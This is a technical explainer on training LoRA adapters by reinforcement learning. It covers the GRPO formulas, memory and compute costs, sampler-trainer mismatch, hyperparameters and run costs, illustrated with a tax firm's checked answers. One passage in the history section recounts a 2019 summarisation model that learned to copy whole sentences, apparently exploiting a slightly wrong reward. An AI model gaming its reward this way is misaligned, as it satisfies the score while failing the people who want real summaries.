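# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning with LoRA: what end users can do and what access they need

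## The question: can a user train a large model by reward at low cost?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning trains a finished language model further, using scores for its own answers. A training program samples answers from the model, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes this adjustment cheaper by training only a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The two techniques arose separately, but researchers and companies have often used them together since about 2025.

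The combination interests people who have a task of their own but no data centre. A small tax firm, for example, might have 500 past client questions, each with an answer that one of its accountants has checked. One client asked how much of the cost of a van she could deduct that year, and another asked whether the sale of an inherited field was taxable. A general-purpose model gets some of these right, but the firm wants it to get more right and, above all, to do better on new questions of the same kind.

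The firm can train a large model by reward at low cost if it has a usable reward, meaning a score for each answer that tracks what the firm cares about, and some way to have the model's weights trained. LoRA works for reinforcement learning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study from Thinking Machines Lab, found that it reached the same peak accuracy on mathematics problems as training that updates every weight of the model. The firm's 500 checked answers give it much of what it needs for the reward, but the maker of a closed model may refuse access to the weights.

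The evidence on LoRA is good but somewhat narrow. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells training built on LoRA, ran its reinforcement learning tests on mathematics problems with known answers, which are more clear-cut than tax questions. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites some support from a separate study of LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights. In that study, LoRA matched or slightly beat full training on a reward learned from human feedback.

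### Weights, policies and rewards

A language model consists of a very large number of weights, which are numbers, mostly arranged in large matrices. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

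A model therefore gives a probability to every possible answer to a question. This makes it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote the policy as π(y|x), the probability of answer y given prompt x, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. All fine-tuning works by changing the weights, which changes these probabilities. The base model is the model before the user's own fine-tuning.

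Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. For each question x and example answer y, it raises the sum of log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y) over all the tokens of y. The tax firm would use its 500 checked answers as the examples. If they contain only verdicts such as "deductible, 3,200", and not the accountant's reasoning, the model will learn to give verdicts without reasoning.

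Reinforcement learning fine-tuning uses the same file differently. The training program gives the model a question and samples several complete answers, called rollouts. (When the model works as an agent, searching a database or filling in a form, a rollout is one complete series of actions.) The grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, gives each rollout a number, called the reward. For the tax firm, the simplest grader is a short program that compares the final figure in the rollout with the figure on file and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A reward is verifiable if a program computes it by checking the answer. The training program then changes the weights to raise the average reward, r(x, y), over answers y sampled from the policy itself.

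In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model learns from answers it generates itself, rather than from answers in the file as in supervised fine-tuning. Only the grader uses the firm's checked answers, which don't need to include worked reasoning. The model generates the reasoning, and the reward favors attempts that reach the correct answer.

Training by reward works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If every rollout for a question fails, they all get 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its own service, says a model cannot improve this way if its success rate at a task is 0% or if it already gets the maximum score. Before paying for training, the tax firm should therefore run the untrained model on its 500 questions several times and measure how often it succeeds.

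### The LoRA formula

Either kind of training can change all the weights or only some. Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning updates a small set, often newly added ones, and LoRA is its most common form. For a weight matrix W in the model, LoRA substitutes

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is frozen, so training doesn't change it. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The user sets the rank, r, and the constant α scales the change. The adapter consists of the trained matrices A and B from every place where the user applies LoRA.

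Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains all 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 in the original matrix. But every column of BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 columns of B, so the adapter can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions. Doubling the rank doubles both this limit and the number of trained weights.

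*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, starts A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour. The method multiplies BA by α/r, where dividing by r means that a user who tries a different rank has less need to retune the other training settings. Thinking Machines Lab used α = 32 throughout, which at rank 16 multiplies BA by two. After training, a program can add the scaled product to W once, and the model then runs as fast as it did before. The user can also keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another.

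Hu and colleagues hypothesised that such a restricted update can be enough because the change a model needs to adapt to a task has a low "intrinsic rank". In their tests on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. Those tests used supervised tasks, such as turning questions into database queries and summarising conversations, so they were not evidence about training by reward, which later experiments tested separately.

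### Where the parts came from

The parts date from 2017 to 2024. This account is historical, and its scores come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

Reinforcement learning had worked best on tasks that a program could score, such as games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to tasks without such a score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

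Ziegler and colleagues applied this to language models two years later. Their labellers chose the best of four texts, and a reward model learned from the choices. For style tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 choices were enough, and people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising took 60,000 choices, and the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The researchers suspected that some labellers had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, in which case the model had learned to maximise a slightly wrong reward. They also subtracted a penalty, β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), from the reward, where π is the model being trained, ρ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows as π's probability for an answer rises above ρ's, which keeps the training from drifting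 towards text that scores well but reads badly.

LoRA began as a solution to a storage problem. A fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 took up 350 GB, so a hundred customised versions needed about 35 TB. Hu and colleagues replaced each full copy with a 35 MB adapter. With these, a hundred versions take about 354 GB, including the one model they share.

Two changes in 2024 simplified the reward side. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, a training rule that scores each rollout relative to others for the same prompt. It therefore doesn't need the extra network that earlier methods trained to estimate the expected reward. GRPO raised the paper's model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Later that year, *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its recipe replaced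 the learned reward model with a checking function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This raised an 8-billion-weight model from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics. A 70-billion-weight model stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve. Adding the old reward model's scores to the check made the results worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the field as having moved from learned preference rewards to verifiable ones. This matters a good deal for the tax firm, because a file of checked answers can now do the job that once took tens of thousands of human comparisons.

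*Tina* (2025) showed early on that LoRA can work with a GRPO-style rule, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. Li and colleagues put the cost of that training at about $9. By July 2026, LoRA was "widely used" for reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models, according to *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026).

### What "lightweight" can mean

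People who call this kind of training lightweight may mean that it trains few parameters, needs little hardware, or takes little data and labour. A reduction in one of these is weak evidence of a reduction in the others.

LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters much more than it reduces memory or arithmetic. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000, but training memory fell only threefold, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the frozen model must stay in memory to produce output. Arithmetic falls even less. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that each pass through the model with LoRA takes slightly more than two thirds of the operations needed for full fine-tuning.

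Hardware needs depend mostly on the size of the frozen model and the amount of sampling, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of sampling. In one of its mathematics experiments, Thinking Machines Lab drew 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, or about 320,000 rollouts. Using a small adapter does not reduce the compute needed for each rollout. The tax firm's run would be much smaller, since one pass through its 500 questions, with 16 rollouts each, takes 8,000 rollouts. With a model of seven billion weights, the firm might manage on a single consumer graphics card, since Li and colleagues report LoRA training of a model that size within 24 GB of memory. A much larger model requires rented machines or a service. The firm then needs no hardware of its own, but it has to pay for someone else's and send its data there.

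LoRA doesn't reduce the data or labour needed. The firm's 500 examples are enough for a trial, with some held back for testing, since OpenAI advises starting with between several dozen and a few hundred. The labour goes into the grader. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* lists expert reasoning in tax analysis among the suitable tasks, provided that a grader can score each answer without human help and that careful experts agree on what is right. Some of the firm's 500 answers will be letters of advice with several caveats, so an accountant would have to go through the file, drop the questions on which two colleagues would differ, and put the rest into a form that a grader can check. In OpenAI's own worked example, a model that answers questions about a company's security policy, the grader's instructions contain the entire policy, a five-step scale and a set of scored sample answers,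 and are far longer than the training examples printed beside them.

At least one tax company, Accordance, has done something like this. It trained a model through OpenAI's service and saw a 40% increase in performance on tax and accounting work, according to *Fine-tuning updates*, an announcement on OpenAI's developer forum. That figure comes from the seller and its customer, so it may be overstated. A tax firm new to the service could not do the same today, because OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. Existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. A new firm could instead use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It could train the model itself or pay for a service such as the one described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds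 support for open-weight models* (2026).

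## How a LoRA adapter is trained by reinforcement learning

A firm that trains an open-weight model on its own machines runs two programs, a sampler that generates the rollouts and a trainer that computes how to change the adapter. Both load the same model, but the sampler has to generate many answers quickly, whereas the trainer has to compute gradients. (The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the training objective changes as that weight increases.) In each training step, the rollouts go from the sampler to the grader, the graded rollouts go to the trainer, and the updated adapter goes back to the sampler. A small run repeats this a few hundred times.

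### One training step

The step begins with a batch of prompts. Suppose the tax firm has kept 100 of its 500 questions for testing and takes a batch of 16, including the van question, from the other 400. The sampler writes eight rollouts for each question. Because it draws each token at random, the eight answers about the van differ. It also records the probability of each token it drew, which the trainer may need later.

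The grader then scores all 128 rollouts. The accountant's figure for the van is 3,200. Two of the eight rollouts for the van end with that figure and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

The trainer turns these rewards into advantages. In GRPO,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean of the eight rewards is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The average over all eight is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The two correct rollouts each get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the six wrong ones each get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

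Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare outcomes. If only one of the eight rollouts had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, and each wrong one would have had −0.38. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* points out. A group needs at least two rollouts, since a single reward has a standard deviation of zero, which makes the formula 0/0. Some versions leave out the division. Thinking Machines Lab only subtracted the mean, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 when two of the eight rollouts are correct.

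Every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. A wrong answer may contain several sound steps and one mistake, and the update makes all of them less likely. This works only because training uses many rollouts, and sound steps appear more often in the correct ones.

Next, the trainer runs each finished rollout through the model, with the current adapter switched on, and computes the log-probability of every token. It combines these with the advantages to get the objective, and then computes gradients for A and B only. If M is the gradient for the whole adapted matrix W', the two gradients are

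gradient of B = (α/r) M Aᵀ

gradient of A = (α/r) Bᵀ M

Since B starts at zero, the gradient of A is zero in the first step, and only B changes. From the second step on, both change.

Finally, the trainer passes the new adapter to the sampler, which uses it for the next batch of questions. For a model with eight billion weights, an adapter of rank 32 is about 175 MB, compared with 16 GB for the whole model, so the transfer can be quick. Swift, an open-source training tool, can send only the adapter, although this may slow sampling slightly. Another tool can add the adapter to the base weights before the transfer. According to verl's *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, this makes sampling faster but takes longer to load and may lose some precision. A very small change to a weight can vanish when the program rounds the sum to 16 bits.

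### The GRPO objective

The advantages tell the trainer which rollouts to favour, and the GRPO objective determines how far it goes in one step. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for part of the open-source training library TRL, gives it in this form:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ( min(ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ) − β KLᵢₜ ) ]

with

ρᵢₜ = π_θ(yᵢₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_old(yᵢₜ | x, earlier tokens)

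Here θ stands for the trained weights, which with LoRA are the entries of every A and B. E is the average over prompts x and the groups of rollouts the sampler draws for them. G is the number of rollouts in a group, yᵢ is the i-th rollout, |yᵢ| is its length in tokens, yᵢₜ is its t-th token, and Âᵢ is its advantage. The user sets ε, which limits the size of the update, and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

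The formula uses three versions of the model. π_θ is the policy being trained, π_old is the policy that generated the rollouts, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the model before training. The KL term compares π_θ with π_ref. The ratio ρ measures how much more or less likely a token has become under π_θ than it was under π_old.

At the first update after sampling, π_θ and π_old are the same, so every ρ equals 1. The gradient is not zero, because changing the weights would still change the numerator, π_θ. At that point the gradient of ρÂ is Â times the gradient of log π_θ, which supervised fine-tuning also uses. Ignoring the penalty, this update is therefore supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with a weight of +1.73 on each of the two correct answers about the van and −0.58 on each of the six wrong ones.

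Clipping matters once the policy has moved. With ε = 0.2, if a token from a correct rollout has become 1.5 times as likely, the unclipped term is 1.5 × 1.73 = 2.60 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The formula takes the smaller term, which is constant, so it stops pushing the token's probability up. The same thing happens in reverse for a wrong rollout when a token's ratio falls below 0.8. But if a token from a wrong rollout has become 1.5 times as likely, the smaller term is the unclipped −0.87, so training still lowers the token's probability.

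By default, TRL makes one update per batch of rollouts, and Hugging Face notes that clipping then has no effect. Clipping matters if the user reuses a batch for several updates, which saves sampling time.

For each token, TRL estimates the KL term as

KLᵢₜ = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

This term is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.25 and the current policy gives it 0.5, the term is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. Some recipes omit the term. For example, GSPO, a later variant that uses one ratio for the whole rollout, sets β to zero, according to Hugging Face's list of published settings.

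### Why LoRA needs no second copy for the reference

Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights, so a program that needs the reference model's probabilities has to keep a second copy of those weights. *GRPO VRAM Requirements For the GPU Poor* (2025), a guide from the company Oxen.ai, estimates that this copy takes 2 bytes per weight, or 16 GB for a model with eight billion weights.

With LoRA, the trainer can recover the original model by leaving out the BA term, so it can compute the reference probabilities from weights already in memory. According to a copy of TRL's documentation on Mintlify, the frozen base automatically serves as the reference when a user trains an adapter with DPO, a related method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The same reasoning applies to GRPO if the user wants the base model as the reference. A user who first trains an adapter on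 example answers and wants to stay close to that version has to merge that adapter into the base or keep it as a second adapter.

The reference still costs time, since each rollout has to go through the model once more. Rottman and colleagues compared 300-step runs with and without the KL penalty on three small models. Leaving it out shortened the runs by about 5% to 11% on average, going by the run times they list, with little change in accuracy. (Their text gives 7–20%, but those numbers seem to be the savings in minutes.)

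### Memory

Adam, the usual optimiser, needs about 16 bytes for every weight it trains. Two hold the weight and two its gradient, four hold a more precise copy of the weight, and eight hold running averages of the gradient and of its square. A frozen weight needs only 2 bytes. For a model with eight billion weights, full fine-tuning therefore takes

8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 GB

which is more than a single 80 GB GPU (graphics processor) can hold. For LoRA, the size of the adapter comes from a count by Thinking Machines Lab. With LoRA on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a rank of 256 gives 0.70 billion adapter weights. The count is proportional to the rank, so at rank 32 it is about 87 million, and the sum becomes

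8 billion × 2 bytes + 87 million × 16 bytes = 16 GB + 1.4 GB = 17.4 GB

The frozen model takes up nearly all of this memory, so a smaller adapter would save little. Storing the model in 4 bits per weight cuts its 16 GB to about 4 GB. Training a LoRA adapter on a 4-bit model is called QLoRA.

A user with many GPUs gains less from LoRA. A paper reposted by HackerNoon uses the same 2 and 16 bytes per weight and finds that a model with seven billion weights needs 15.12 GB on one GPU with LoRA, while full fine-tuning spread over eight GPUs needs 14 GB on each. A laboratory that already has eight GPUs can manage without LoRA, but a small firm may have only one GPU.

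These sums leave out two large items. The sampler keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token it has written, which grows with the number and length of the rollouts. The trainer keeps activations, the outputs of each layer, because it needs them to compute gradients. LoRA saves little memory on activations because, as Raschka explains, gradients for an adapter in an early layer still have to pass back through all the later ones.

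*Memory Efficient RL*, by the makers of the open-source training tool Unsloth, shows how this fills an 80 GB GPU. In a standard set-up, the sampler and the trainer get 40 GB each, and each uses 16 GB of that for its own copy of the model. This leaves the sampler 24 GB for its cache and the trainer 24 GB for activations, gradients and optimiser data. With Unsloth, the two programs share one copy, which frees 16 GB. Since sampling and training alternate, each can also use all of the remaining 64 GB in its turn.

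With long rollouts, the model's weights can account for only a small part of the memory that training needs. Unsloth reports that training Llama 3.1 8B with eight rollouts per prompt and a context of 20,000 tokens requires 510.8 GB with TRL and 54.3 GB with its own tool. One reason the totals are so large is that a simple trainer stores a score for every possible next token at every position. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so eight rollouts of 20,000 tokens produce about 20 billion scores, or 41 GB at 2 bytes each. Unsloth now processes the scores in chunks to avoid storing them all at once. The comparison comes from the maker of one of the two tools, and TRL may have improved since. A user who runs out of memory will probably save more by shortening the rollouts than by reducing the adapter's rank.

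The table lists what the tools' makers report for LoRA on different hardware.

| Hardware | Model | What fits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One T4 (16 GB) | Qwen3-4B | 40 steps in 40 minutes, two rollouts per prompt | Unsloth |
| One 24 GB GPU | Qwen3-VL-8B, 4-bit base | Context of 32,000 tokens | Unsloth |
| One H100 (80 GB) | Qwen3-32B, 16-bit base | Context of 6,144 tokens, two rollouts per prompt | Unsloth |
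| Eight 80 GB GPUs | 70 billion weights or more | Reinforcement learning possible | verl |

For comparison, Hugging Face's example script for training a 72-billion-weight model without LoRA uses 40 GPUs, 32 for the trainer and 8 for the sampler.

### Arithmetic and running time

Thinking Machines Lab gets its figure of about two thirds for the arithmetic by counting the multiplications for one token and one N × N weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications, N² for each of three operations. The forward pass computes the output Wx. The backward pass computes the gradient for the input x, which the earlier layers need, and the gradient for W itself.

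LoRA still has to do the forward pass and the gradient for the input, which take 2N². It skips the gradient for W. Instead, it does all three operations for A and B, which have N × R entries each, where R is the rank. That adds 3NR for each matrix, or 6NR together. The ratio is

(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

With N = 4,096, this is 0.68 at rank 32 and 0.79 at rank 256. The count leaves out the attention calculation, which compares tokens with one another and can be substantial for long texts.

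The two-thirds figure covers only the trainer's pass, but a run also has to generate the rollouts. Generating a token takes one forward pass, which adds N² per matrix. With rollouts included, full fine-tuning needs 4N² and LoRA about 3N², so the saving falls from a third to a quarter. If the run also uses a reference model, the totals rise to 5N² and about 4N², and the saving falls to a fifth.

The saving in running time is probably smaller still. The trainer can process all the tokens of a finished rollout at once, but the sampler has to generate them one at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently. Hugging Face calls generation "often the main bottleneck" but doesn't give its share of the running time, which depends on rollout length and hardware. Cutting the trainer's work by a third saves about 17% of the running time if sampling takes half of it, and about 7% if sampling takes 80%.

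The memory that LoRA frees can also speed up a run by letting the trainer process more sequences at once. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the developer kalomaze describes training a model with four billion weights in prime-rl, an open-source tool, using one H100 for the trainer and another for the sampler. The trainer could process four sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time with LoRA, but only one with full fine-tuning.

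### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The sampler and the trainer can load identical weights and still compute different probabilities for the same token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to differences in numerical precision, low-level code, and the order in which the programs add numbers. The order affects the result because computers round after each addition. The probabilities usually differ only by a tiny amount, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports cases where the two programs assigned the highest probability to different tokens.

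This matters because the GRPO formula assumes that the rollouts come from the policy that the trainer is changing. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer, with the same weights, computes 0.12. The token then turns up in the rollouts less often than it should. The standard remedy, importance sampling, multiplies the token's contribution by

k = trainer's probability / sampler's probability

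which is 1.2 here. This makes up for the shortfall on average. But if the sampler's figure is 0.001 and the trainer's is 0.05, k is 50, and one odd token can dominate the whole update. Most tools therefore cap the ratio, which introduces a small bias but keeps the updates steadier. TRL applies such a cap by default when it uses the sampler vLLM, according to the documentation on Mintlify, and Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists it as on by default too.

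Users have more reason to worry about these disagreements when they train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. In the ordinary, or dense, model that Yu and colleagues measured, the disagreements were small and looked like rounding errors. They were much larger in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different sub-network and the effect then spreads through the later layers. Yu and colleagues propose a cap that is tighter for tokens the model is confident about. It gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they trained.

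A sampler that uses older weights than the trainer causes a more serious mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on a number puzzle for 40 steps. With a 16-bit sampler that received the new weights at every step, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. With an 8-bit sampler, accuracy reached 26.4% without correction, 43.2% with a capped ratio, and 46.5% with another correction. When the sampler kept its original weights for all 40 steps, accuracy fell to 0.2% without correction and reached 32.0% with the best correction.

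These were short runs on a very small model, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But the runs suggest that a user can save memory with a coarser sampler as long as the correction stays on, and should send the sampler every new adapter, which is a small file.

### Settings that work

To train with TRL, a user writes a short script that specifies the model, dataset, reward function and LoRA settings. The complete example in *GRPO VRAM Requirements For the GPU Poor* is about 99 lines long. The reward function receives the rollouts and any other columns of the dataset, such as the accountant's figures, and returns one number per rollout.

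One of the two settings that matter most for LoRA is which matrices to adapt. A language model's layers contain attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many users followed it. Thinking Machines Lab found this clearly worse than adapting the MLP matrices, both in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Adapter size does not explain the gap. In a supervised test, an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion weights did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 0.24 billion. Also adapting the attention matrices brought no further gain over the MLP matrices alone, but adapting everything is a safe default, which is set in TRL with "all-linear".

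The other is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. LoRA needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found a factor of 9.8 in supervised tests on 14 models, and about the same in its reinforcement learning runs. No one has a good theoretical explanation for this yet. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works badly.

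Short runs may need an even higher learning rate because an adapter learns slowly at first. While B is still close to zero, changes to A have almost no effect. Thinking Machines Lab suggests a factor of about 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, based on evidence it calls anecdotal. This would apply to the tax firm, since at 16 questions per step, one pass through its 400 training questions takes 25 steps and three passes take 75.

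Published learning rates vary. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the results of Thinking Machines Lab used 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights, and the two reward curves matched over 500 steps. Its sample code for a smaller model uses 0.00005, and Rottman and colleagues used 0.000005. A user will probably have to try two or three values. The exact value matters somewhat less with LoRA, which worked well over a wider range of rates than full fine-tuning did in the mathematics tests.

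The same guide recommends a rank between 1 and 32 for reinforcement learning and uses eight rollouts per prompt. It also advises a batch size below 32, because LoRA sometimes performs poorly with large batches. That advice is based on a supervised experiment, whereas kalomaze trained adapters by reinforcement learning with batches of 4,096 rollouts and came close to full fine-tuning on a sorting task. The guide's advice would therefore not be a good reason to shrink the batches of a run that is going well.

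The sources disagree about whether the standard scaling factor, α/r, makes adapters of higher rank learn more slowly at first. kalomaze found that with a fixed α, these adapters had smaller gradients and learned more slowly for about the first 15 steps, and so used α/√r instead. Thinking Machines Lab used α/r and saw almost identical early learning curves at every rank. A user who picks one rank and tunes the learning rate for it can ignore the question.

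### What a run costs

*Tina*, from April 2025, is still the best-documented example of a cheap run. It started from a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers, and ran the sampler and the trainer on the same two L40S GPUs, which cost about $1 an hour each. The best version took 450 steps and cost $9, including $1 for evaluation. It scored 43.33% on AIME24, a set of competition problems, up from the starting model's 23.33%.

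AIME24 has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from seven correct answers to 13, and luck may account for part of it. *Tina* also tested Open-RS3, a fully fine-tuned model with the same starting point, and it too got 43.33%. LoRA therefore matched the score of full fine-tuning here, at a very low price.

More recent run times point to similar costs. Rottman and colleagues' 2026 experiments used a single 32 GB V100, a GPU model first released in 2017. Training Qwen2.5-3B for 300 steps took about two hours, which would cost around $2 at the hourly rate in *Tina*. A Llama model of similar size took nearly three hours. Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of the three, took almost six, so the number of weights is a poor guide to cost. Longer rollouts could explain Gemma's longer run time.

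The price of the best run also excludes the cost of the other runs. *Tina*'s main runs cost between $32 and $94 each, including evaluation, and all the paper's experiments together cost $526. The tax firm should expect to pay for several runs to get a usable one, because it will have to try out learning rates and correct mistakes in its grader.

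## How small an adapter reinforcement learning needs

LoRA's smallest rank is 1, which lets the adapter change each weight matrix in only one direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-1 adapter on all layers has about three million weights, or one for every 2,700 in the model. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, adapters of this size have usually matched full fine-tuning, and one group of researchers got much of the gain by training only 13 numbers. These results make rank easier for users to choose, but they also raise the question of how much the model learns to do that it couldn't do before.

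### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab ran its main reinforcement learning tests on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It avoided Qwen models here because they were pretrained on data that improves their math, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. The lab tried a range of learning rates for every adapter size and for full fine-tuning, so that a badly chosen rate would not put either method at a disadvantage. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs.

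A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mostly harder problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The learning curves were almost identical for all adapter sizes and for full fine-tuning, and results were similar on competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. With both methods, the model's answers became longer, and it began to backtrack and check its own work.

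Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training, so it matters that others have repeated its result. Hugging Face reproduced the work with rank 1, although it compared only rewards during training, not accuracy on new problems. Rank 1 also kept up with full fine-tuning in mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, which describes runs of 50 steps on Qwen3-1.7B with 256 rollouts per step and separately tuned learning rates.

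The most detailed reproduction is *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student report by Gernitis. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA at five ranks and with full fine-tuning, three times each. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose from 37.5% to 55.0% with rank 1 and to 55.3% with full fine-tuning. The test had only 100 problems, so a difference of a few points means little. Rank 4 averaged 46.7%, and there is no obvious reason why it should do worse than rank 1.

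### How many bits a reward can carry

Thinking Machines Lab had expected this result, based on how much information each training method provides. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example answer can provide information, but in reinforcement learning the only outside information is the reward. A reward that only marks the answer right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the answer is.

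The lab also gives a more formal version. Let R be the reward function, which the trainer doesn't know in advance. For each rollout, the trainer computes an update g = S × Adv, where S is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability and Adv is its advantage. The mutual information I(g; R) is the number of bits that g reveals about R, and the entropy H(Adv) measures, also in bits, how uncertain the advantage is before the grader has scored the rollout. Then

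I(g; R | history) ≤ I(S, Adv; R | history) = I(Adv; R | S, history) ≤ H(Adv)

The first step holds because the trainer computes g from S and Adv, and a calculation can't add information. The equality holds because S depends only on the model and the text it sampled, so S alone provides no new information about R. The last step holds because a quantity can't provide more bits of information than its entropy. If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits, or one bit for two values.

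In GRPO, a rollout's advantage can take more than two values because it depends on the other rollouts in the group. But the trainer computes the advantages for a group of eight from eight right-or-wrong rewards, so the group still provides at most eight bits of information.

The actual amount is often lower. In the tax firm's example, the model got the van question right a quarter of the time, so each reward for that question carries 0.81 bits. A question the model gets right once in a hundred times yields 0.08 bits per rollout, and one it never gets right yields no information.

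The rewards for the 320,000 rollouts in Thinking Machines Lab's MATH experiment supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. Earlier research on synthetic data found that neural networks can store about two bits per weight. At that rate, the three million weights of a rank-1 adapter can hold six million bits, about 19 times that maximum. The tax firm would need even less capacity. Three passes through its 400 training questions, with eight rollouts each, give 9,600 rollouts and at most 9,600 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes.

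The margin is much smaller for a very long run. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or 5.3 million rollouts in total. If each rollout supplies about one bit, a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, which has room for six million bits, would only just hold that much. R1-Zero is a far larger model, so its rank-1 adapter would have more room. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but its experiments did not test this.

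The figure of two bits per weight comes from ordinary networks, and adapters might store less. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this by training adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Random tokens follow no pattern, so an adapter can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight on two small Qwen2.5 models, which supports the lab's estimate, but only 1.3 on Pythia-410M, an older model. At that lower rate, three million weights would hold about four million bits, which is less than R1-Zero's rewards could have supplied. These measurements were still rising when training stopped, so the true capacities are probably somewhat higher.

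The bound applies to policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, when each rollout gets a single reward at the end. Other methods could learn more from each rollout, for example by training the model to predict how its environment will respond. A grader that scores every step or token also supplies more information, so training with one might need a higher rank.

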